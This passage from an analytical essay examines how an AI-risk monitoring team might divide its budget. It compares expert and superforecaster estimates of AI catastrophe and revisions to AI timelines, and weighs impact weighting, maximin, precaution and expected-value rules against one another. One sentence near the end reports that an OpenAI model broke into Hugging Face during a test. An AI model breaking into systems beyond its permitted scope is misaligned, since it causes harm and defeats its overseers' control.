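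Adding the risks together would also be a mistake, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated they are. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85 percent. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about correlation, though they think the risks are probably correlated.

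### Tournaments and later panels

Forecasting tournaments offer a partial check, because some participants have forecast accurately before. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI or other risks, and others were "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. They spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes the results for both groups. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of that group ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

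The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the participants on 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The short-term record therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35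 percent.

LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Their estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gives a 0.08 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 if AI is still only a capable assistant then, and a 1 percent chance if it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

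| Who answered | Harm caused by AI | By | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (a million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent) | late 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity, slow progress | 2030 | 0.08% (median) |
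| LEAP experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity, rapid progress | 2030 | 1% (median) |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Most of these rows do not contradict each other, since they concern different harms over different periods, but the first two are hard to reconcile. The LEAP experts put about a quarter of their 62 percent before 2031, or roughly 16 percent. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single type of risk over a slightly shorter period, even though their death threshold was 20,000 times higher. Some of the gap may come from the Delphi rubric, which also counted harms such as the loss of democratic norms. The Delphi figure is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. Saeri and colleagues say their results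 agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard for a monitoring team, since an error of that size could easily change which failure should get the budget.

Small differences in wording also matter. Some LEAP questions ask people to predict what other panellists will conclude, because there is no other way to settle whether, say, AI progress was "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported some of these answers as ordinary probabilities, and corrected its account after critics objected.

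### Should policy use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count how often it happened in a set of similar past cases, known as a reference class. This works well for car insurers because last year's drivers are much like this year's. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

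Another way is to calculate the probability from a well-supported theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroid size increases, and can extend the pattern to impacts that nobody has seen. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which the forecaster's past accuracy might support. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that ordinary scoring barely detects exaggeration of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under the Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster scored better.

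They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that some scoring rules give an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to answer near the top of their range. This last point is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks one in a million and 1 percent are equally likely to be right should answer about 0.5 percent, the average of the two, and these scoring rules reward reporting that average honestly.

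Forecasters have replied that everyone who discusses a risk is already estimating it. An official who calls a danger "negligible" is giving a vague probability, which listeners will interpret in different ways. When people use numbers, they can see where they disagree and how much a new event should change their minds. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the crowd's estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus of the probability of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing confident denials.

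The Ukraine example is a good argument for putting numbers on questions that will be resolved within months. The argument is weaker for extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about. Results from the tournament's short-term questions didn't show which of two groups was more accurate, though their estimates of the probability of extinction differ eightfold. Still, the forecasters seem right that people who refuse to give a number have to judge the probability anyway. Even a policy meant to work across a range of probabilities needs someone to state the range.

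Much of the dispute also has little bearing on monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the probability estimates to justify burdensome public measures, such as restricting the open release of models, to people who reasonably reject the estimates' assumptions. They accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. A developer that moves two researchers from one set of tests to another needs much less justification than a government that bans a product. A regulator that orders every company to run the same tests is somewhere in between.

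Their point about scoring also applies mainly to tiny probabilities. The Delphi figures are large enough to test roughly against events. If 18 risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by late 2030, the expected number of catastrophes is at least 1.8, however the risks are correlated. The figures will look too low if several occur and too high if none does, though correlation would make the absence of catastrophes weaker evidence. The test will also require someone to judge whether, for example, "global democratic collapse" has happened.

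### How far estimates move

Estimates of harm from AI depend on forecasts of AI capabilities, which have changed sharply within a few months. An estimate that changes this quickly is a poor basis for a fixed annual budget.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is a useful case because it publishes its revisions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Yet the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder"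 from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts and wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, the forecasts changed much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance of it happening before 2029.

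The main new evidence was METR's estimate of how fast the AI company Anthropic was progressing. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI was adding 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, times the old pace, which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

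It is sensible to revise a forecast in response to this evidence, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. When METR recalculated under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only 8 percent. METR calls the 80 percent a guess. In the public version of its report, it also removed the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change, so outsiders can't check that part.

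Other informed people expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP answers from April and May on when AI will outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert's date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, both assuming it happens this century. These experts answered about six months before METR's report, so they might give earlier dates now. But the gap was already wide when they answered. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a narrower milestone, was then mid-2028.

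Forecasts from large panels also change less over time. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers that 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

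That steadiness could come from good judgement or from slow learning. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Earlier surveys raise a similar doubt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews surveys of AI researchers and finds that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a 2018 publication to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or were repeating an old habit of predicting that such AI was 15 to 25 years away.

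The LEAP figures show roughly how much such revisions change a risk estimate. Suppose AI progress by 2030 can only be slow or rapid. The figures put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance gets an overall risk of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 0.26 percent. Someone who gives it a 60 percent chance gets about 0.63 percent. Moving from 20 to 60 percent therefore multiplies the estimated risk by about 2.4, even if nothing else changes.

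### Which comparisons the evidence supports

Comparisons are most reliable between failures that already happen often. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. Reported losses are incomplete, but they give forecasters a baseline. The median LEAP expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 1.5 times as much, if it is rapid. The estimated probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2030 differs by a factor of more than twelve between the same two scenarios.

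The Delphi results support some coarse comparisons among the severe risks, at least as a record of what these experts believe. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent, with an interval starting at 16.9 percent, while six of the 24 risks averaged below 10 percent. Another panel of similar experts would probably also put dangerous capabilities above most of those six.

The order within the top group is much less certain. Dangerous capabilities averaged 4.9 points higher than competitive dynamics. If we treat the two averages as independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the order could easily be reversed. This is only an approximation, because some experts rated both risks. The gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks is half a point, and an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in either category.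 A team that gave one of these risks more money because of its rank would be relying on noise.

No panel measured how much harm monitoring would avert, which is the comparison a team most needs. The drop between the two Delphi scenarios doesn't measure this, because Saeri and colleagues did not define the mitigations or ask which of them would work, and they point out that a higher risk has more room to fall. The drop was about 10 points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, even though a company can test its model for dangerous capabilities but not for a race between companies.

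The hardest comparison is the one in the two-failure example, between a familiar failure with good records and a speculative one without them. The team's range for *p* spans a factor of 50, from 0.001 to 0.05, and the team needs to know whether *p* is above or below 0.012. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament spanned a factor of 48, so a range that wide is realistic, and no published panel could tell the team which side of 0.012 *p* is on. This uncertainty wouldn't matter if the speculative loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000. The threshold would then fall to 0.00012, below the team's entire range, and monitoring the speculative failure would avert more harm at every value of *p* the team considers possible.

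## Should monitoring go to the failures with the worst consequences?

A team that cannot tell how likely a failure is may still have a fair idea of how bad it would be. An engineered pandemic would do more harm than a fake legal citation, however likely each is. So the team could ignore the probabilities and focus on the failures with the worst consequences. Impact weighting and maximin are two rules for doing this, but they can lead to opposite budgets.

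Under *impact weighting*, a team divides its effort by severity alone, or nearly so. In the simplest version, each failure's share of the budget is proportional to its loss. In the example with two failures, the losses are 20 and 1,000, so the speculative failure gets 1,000/1,020, or 98 percent, of the budget. This split is the same whatever *p* is. It averts an expected loss of 24.6 if *p* is 0.05 and 0.6 if *p* is 0.001, while monitoring only the familiar failure averts 6 in both cases.

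Under *maximin*, a team compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that the statistician Abraham Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's work on games. Wald replaced the opposing player with Nature, so a cautious decision maker assumes that Nature will always pick the most harmful state.

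A team using impact weighting needs only a list of losses, while a team using maximin also needs to know which states are possible and what each option would achieve in them. Suppose nobody had the authority to act on a warning about the speculative failure. The maximin team would see that spending money on monitoring it averts nothing, but the impact-weighting team would still spend 98 percent of its money there.

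### A very large and very unlikely failure

Suppose the team adds a third failure, which would cause a loss of 10,000. The team is confident that the probability of this failure is at most 0.0001. Spending the whole budget on it would again avert half of the expected loss, or at most 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5.

| Failure | Loss | Probability | Loss averted by the whole budget | Share under impact weighting |
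|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Speculative | 1,000 | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.5 to 25 | 9.1% |
| Remote | 10,000 | at most 0.0001 | at most 0.5 | 90.7% |

Watching the familiar failure averts at least twelve times as much harm as watching the remote one in every state, yet impact weighting gives the remote failure 91 percent of the budget. Even if both uncertain probabilities are at the top of their ranges, the impact-weighted plan averts only about 2.7 in total. Spending the whole budget on the familiar failure averts 6 in every state, so it dominates the impact-weighted plan.

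The team needs only an upper bound on a probability to see this. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends similar reasoning, called breakeven analysis, for regulators who know the range of possible outcomes but not the probabilities within it. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it.

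Impact weighting goes wrong here because it implicitly assumes that all the failures are equally likely. If they were, dividing the budget in proportion to loss would give the same shares as dividing it in proportion to expected loss. Sunstein criticises the general form of this assumption, the principle of insufficient reason, which treats unknown probabilities as equal. He calls it arbitrary because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal either. The monitoring team even knows that they are unequal, since one failure is at least 6,000 times as likely as another (0.6 against 0.0001).

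The shares also depend on which failures the team thought to list. Adding the remote failure cut the speculative failure's share from 98 to 9 percent, although nobody had learned anything new about the speculative failure. If someone then thought of a failure with a loss of 100,000, it would get 90 percent, so this method favors whoever can imagine the largest loss.

Weighting failures by impact works better when their probabilities are roughly similar. For example, the 18 risks that the Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues thought most likely to become catastrophic differ far less in probability than in possible losses. A team that trusted those probabilities and could estimate the losses could reasonably rank the 18 risks by loss. But losses are hard to estimate for catastrophes that have never happened.

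### What counts as the worst outcome

A maximin team gets different answers depending on what it counts. In the example with two failures, the expected loss without any monitoring is 12 from the familiar failure and 1,000*p* from the speculative one. Subtracting the loss averted leaves the expected loss that people still suffer:

$$S(d,p) = 12 + 1000p - A(d,p) = 6 + 6d + (1000 - 500d)\,p$$

For every split, this loss is largest when *p* is 0.05, where it equals 56 − 19*d*. The worst case is therefore 56 if the team watches only the familiar failure and 37 if it watches only the speculative one. A maximin team that counts loss suffered spends its whole budget on the speculative failure.

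If the same team counts loss averted, it tries to maximize the minimum loss its work could avert. That minimum occurs at *p* = 0.001, where the loss averted is 6 − 5.5*d*. Watching only the familiar failure guarantees 6, compared with 0.5 for watching only the speculative one, so the team now spends nothing on the speculative failure.

Both counts use expected losses, which average over whether each failure happens and whether the monitor catches it. The team could count actual losses instead. No monitor catches everything, so under any split both failures could happen and go unnoticed, for a total loss of 1,020. Every split has the same worst case, so maximin cannot choose between them. Phillips-Robins (2022) raises the same problem for pandemic policy in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*. Many policies would reduce the danger of a pandemic, but none rules out the worst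 one, so an official cannot choose a policy by asking which one does.

| What the team counts | Worst state | Worst outcome | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss suffered | *p* = 0.05 | 56 − 19*d* | Everything on the speculative failure |
| Expected loss averted | *p* = 0.001 | 6 − 5.5*d* | Everything on the familiar failure |
| Actual loss suffered | Both failures happen and the monitor misses both | 1,020 | None |

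The first two answers differ because the expected loss without monitoring depends on *p*. It is 62 if *p* is 0.05 and only 13 if *p* is 0.001. Loss suffered includes this initial difference, so the state with the higher probability is the worst one whatever the team does. If the team counts only the loss that monitoring averts, the worst state is the one where effort on the speculative failure does the least good.

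In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor derived maximin from a set of axioms, which are basic requirements for a reasonable choice. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that the axioms still lead to maximin when different states allow different outcomes, as long as the possible outcomes overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, the axioms also allow a decision maker to ignore the bad states. The two ends of the team's range fit that description, because the loss is between 37 and 56 at *p* = 0.05 and between 7 and 12.5 at *p* = 0.001. If those were the only two states, Milnor's axioms would not require the team to plan for the worse one.

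Loss suffered still seems the better measure. People care how much harm comes to them, and wasted monitoring matters mainly because the effort could have prevented harm elsewhere. Most advocates of precaution also mean the greatest loss suffered when they refer to the worst case. A manager who has to defend the budget may prefer the other measure, because the manager's worst result could be a year spent looking for a danger that never existed.

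Applying maximin to loss suffered also gives a sensible answer about the remote failure. With every probability at the top of its range, spending the whole budget on the speculative failure averts a loss of 25, compared with 6 for the familiar failure and 0.5 for the remote one. Maximin therefore gives nothing to the remote failure, which received 91 percent of the budget under impact weighting.

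### The case for precaution

Many people who favour focusing on worst cases appeal to the *precautionary principle*, a family of principles that call for protective action before a harm is scientifically established. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. At a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

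One argument for such principles is historical. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, found that governments had often responded late to new dangers and that serious, lasting harm had followed. He also found that in many supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had adopted no regulation at all. In others, the measures were limited and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel attributes the late responses to influential parties that gain from delay now, while the harm is uncertain or far away. An AI company competing to release a model has a similar reason to put off looking for remote dangers.

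The best-known argument for maximin itself comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice. Rawls did not recommend it for all decisions. According to Sunstein, he thought it most suitable when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
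- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a "core precautionary principle" on these conditions. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B seems clearly better, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot.

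Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster someone can invent. Jeroen Hopster lists other names for this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Phillips-Robins argues that the requirement defeats the purpose of the principle. A chance that is acceptable for an accident at a nuclear power plant might be far too high for the escape of a new pathogen, so officials need numbers to set the threshold for each danger. They might as well use those numbers in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

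This objection is only partly right, because a threshold can require much less information than a full comparison. The team can exclude the remote failure with an upper bound of 0.0001 on its probability. That bound could be too low by a factor of ten without changing the result, since watching the remote failure would avert more harm than watching the familiar one only if its probability were above 0.0012. But some rough bound does seem necessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes David Resnik's version of the principle, in which plausibility is judged by scientific arguments such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power, and a plausible threat need not be even minimally probable. OpenAI's "plausible" criterion, which requires a causal path to severe harm, is similar. The remote failure could pass both tests and still be a poor use of the monitoring budget.

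Gardiner's own examples suggest that judgments of credibility can be wrong. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good cases for his principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein writes that the examples of crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's basis for his principle, the claim that it matches people's intuitions about the central cases. The paper argues that precaution consists of varied practices that nobody can rank on one scale of strength.

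Sunstein is one of the precautionary principle's main critics, but he has defended a narrower version. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he based a similar principle on three observations. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians delay when the costs of a precaution come immediately and the benefits come much later. Third, uncertainty in Knight's sense differs from measurable risk. Only the third is a reason to move towards maximin. The first two imply that people do too little even by the standard of expected value, so someone who accepts ordinary probabilities can agree with them.

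In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson argues that maximin suits AI because AI's risks are both uncertain and possibly catastrophic. He was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that governments should not base policy on unreliable probabilities of extinction. Tokson answers that regulators have long acted on dangers they could not measure, such as pandemics.

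Tokson's evidence includes a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something equivalent. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a much lower median for extinction by 2100, so the figure depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. The survey is also in tension with the case for maximin, because a regulator who believed the 10 percent figure could justify strong measures by expected value and would not need a rule for unknown probabilities. But Tokson calls the figure a best guess under substantial uncertainty, and such a guess can show that a threat is credible without establishing how likely it is.

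### The main objections

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks of their own. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he argues that a strong version of the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each could cause harm. He thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks, such as dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook others, such as the side effects of regulation. Air travel worries people more than heat waves do, partly because air crashes are easier to recall.

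The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, a principle that demands regulation for any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. Gardiner's version applies only under limited conditions. Maximin can also give an answer when every option is risky. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. If the treatment fails, the total loss is 17, compared with at most 12 without treatment, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice, though many people would probably expect precaution to mean trying to save the lake.

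The choice is harder when either option could lead to the same catastrophe. Phillips-Robins gives the example of research on new pathogens, which might provide the means to stop the next pandemic or might cause it. If the worst cases are equally bad, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, and people have to ask which worst case is more likely.

Precautions can also mean losing large benefits. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He imagines a technology whose net effect could range from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $2 billion a year. Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, favours a ban because a ban guarantees a net effect of zero, even though a rich country could easily absorb the loss.

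Defenders can answer that this case fails Rawls's second condition, because people care a great deal about $2 billion. Critics can then object that the principle is trivial, because everyone already agrees with it if it applies only where precautions cost almost nothing. Sunstein looks for a middle course by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. The principle might then be more than trivial, because it could justify a precaution that costs something, but much less than the difference between the worst cases.

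Sunstein also argues that following maximin could use up a budget on a few of many possible catastrophes. He imagines a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and an equal number of hazards that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. Eliminating any one hazard is expensive. Under maximin, the society would spend heavily on every catastrophic hazard, but after dealing with even one it might have no money left to address a serious harm with a 90 percent chance of happening.

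One possible reply is that a society should compare whole plans instead of applying maximin to each hazard separately. In the three-failure example, this kept any money from going to the remote failure. Gardiner's credibility requirement would also shorten the list of hazards. But neither reply fully answers Sunstein. Suppose the monitoring team has ten speculative failures, each with a loss of 1,000 and a probability between 0.001 and 0.05, along with the familiar one. The worst-case expected loss is 506 if the team spends its whole budget on the familiar failure and 487 if it spends it on any one of the speculative failures. So under maximin, the familiar failure gets nothing despite having a 60 percent chance of happening, even though spending on a speculative failure removes only 5 percent of the speculative failures' worst-case expected loss.

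The problem comes from giving catastrophes absolute priority. In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that a precautionary rule of this kind conflicts with other plausible requirements of rational choice. Under the rule, an act is better if it is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to lead to one. For example, suppose two monitoring plans leave the same chance of mass death, but one makes large frauds less likely. The rule ranks the plans equally, although the one that reduces the risk of fraud is plainly better.

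Some defenders replied that Peterson's proof assumes people can compare all the probabilities and values involved, while precaution matters most when they cannot. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, showed that the conflict remains without that assumption. Stewart allows that a defender might drop the second part of the rule and let ordinary considerations decide between plans that are equally safe from catastrophe, but also extends Peterson's proof to another version of the principle that has no such part. These results do not rule out all caution, and Stewart describes an alternative that allows both precaution and trade-offs.

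Other compromises give worst cases extra weight but still count other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends such principles by appeal to risk-avoidance, a special concern with bad outcomes that people can have even when they know the probabilities. Its author considers this a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Sunstein mentions experiments in which people chose how to distribute goods in a society. Most favoured the highest average income or welfare, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. A monitoring team could similarly guarantee some effort for each credible catastrophe and put the rest where it expects to do the most good.

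### Does maximin assume infinite risk aversion?

Economists have often objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. A risk-averse person gives up some expected gain to reduce the chance of a bad result, and an infinitely risk-averse person would give up any gain to avoid a tiny chance of the worst result. Richard Musgrave made this criticism of Rawls in 1974, arguing that people would probably accept a slightly lower guaranteed minimum for a chance of much larger gains.

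Sunstein rejects the charge of infinite risk aversion for cases where people know nothing about the probabilities. Calling someone infinitely risk averse implies they turned down a bet despite knowing the odds were good. If nobody knows the odds, a person who avoids the worst case has not shown how much expected gain they would give up.

Some critics reply that such cases do not exist. The economist Milton Friedman held that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Phillips-Robins makes a similar argument about officials, who have to choose some policy and so place an implicit bet even when they do nothing. Sunstein answers that choices reveal people's beliefs, which may have no good basis. His two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers also imply probabilities, but this does not mean the dogs are never uncertain.

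Both sides have a point in the monitoring example. A team that gives its whole budget to the speculative failure makes the same choice as a team that estimates *p* at more than 0.012. It may have no evidence for such an estimate, so the choice does not prove that the team knows anything about *p*. But anyone affected by the decision can fairly ask whether a *p* above 0.012 is reasonable, and the team cannot avoid the question by saying it uses maximin.

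Sunstein also concedes that the charge can succeed when people know the range a probability falls in. If the probability of a terrible outcome is known to be between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, following an unqualified maximin rule could mean eliminating the risk at enormous cost, even though every value in that range is small. He thinks regulators usually face ranges like this and that complete uncertainty is rare.

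The team's range for *p* makes it vulnerable to this version of the charge. Suppose the familiar failure would cause a loss of 80 instead of 20. Its expected loss is then 48, and watching it averts 24. Watching the speculative failure averts 25 if *p* is 0.05 and 0.5 if *p* is 0.001. A maximin team that counts loss suffered still watches only the speculative failure. Compared with watching the familiar one, this averts 1 more at the top of the range and 23.5 less at the bottom. Someone could defend that choice only if they were almost certain that *p* was near the top, or cared an extraordinary amount about the worst state.

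Despite these criticisms, Sunstein accepts strong precautions in some cases. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst case does not cause very large losses. He also considers strong protective measures reasonable when people face a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He names AI as one example, and accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

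### Monitoring compared with bans

Most of this debate is about banning or restricting a technology. Monitoring leaves the technology in use, so the objection about lost benefits is much weaker. A company that tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge can still release it if the results are reassuring. Monitoring can take substantial resources, such as the computing power OpenAI uses for it, but this burden is usually small compared with giving up the model.

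Restrictions imposed in response to a test can still remove some of the benefits. OpenAI treats a model as dangerous when the company cannot rule the danger out, so an inconclusive test can lead to the same restrictions as a clear warning. A monitoring team that adds poor tests may therefore cause restrictions that a direct comparison of harms and benefits would not justify.

Monitoring can also create danger. Investigating a scientific uncertainty can itself create catastrophic risk, according to a research summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded projects. The summary mentions gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities. AI testing has already caused harm on a smaller scale, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A team looking for dangerous capabilities therefore has to count the risks of its own experiments,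 including the risk that someone steals the results.

Monitoring does have an advantage when a harm would be irreversible. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of such a harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays a small amount now to keep a choice open. Early monitoring can serve this purpose if it finds the danger while people can still act, but not if the first detectable sign is the catastrophe itself.

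The many-hazards objection applies fully to monitoring. A team that can study only eight of forty failure modes gives up studying the other thirty-two, however small a burden each test is compared with a ban. Rawls's second condition for using maximin, that the team care very little about the benefits it gives up, usually fails within that fixed budget, because those benefits include protecting people from frauds and unsafe medical advice that are already happening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the minimum guaranteed by maximin should be acceptable, but no split of the team's budget can rule out a loss of 1,000.

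Precaution is a better reason to enlarge the budget than to reallocate it. If a company adds a tenth to the example's budget and spends it on the speculative failure, the extra monitoring averts between 0.05 and 2.5, and the team still averts 6 by watching the familiar failure. The company gives up only money, which may matter very little to it compared with a catastrophe. Moving the same amount from the familiar failure would instead sacrifice 0.6 of protection that the team could count on.

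The principle does not specify how large the addition should be. Phillips-Robins complains that precaution offers little more guidance than "Do something!" when there are many proposals and limited resources. Even new money could go to either failure, and in the example, spending it on the speculative one averts more harm only if *p* is above 0.012.

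## Should monitoring follow probability times harm?

A team that has to judge whether *p* is above 0.012 can try to estimate how likely each value of *p* is. Under the expected-value rule, for each split, the team multiplies the loss averted at each value of *p* by the probability of that value and adds up the results. It then picks the split with the highest total.

### Effort and the size of a risk

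People often shorten this rule to "spend the most on the biggest risks", where a risk's size is its probability times its harm. Saeri and colleagues describe similar advice in ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management: rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. But there may be little anyone can do about a big risk.

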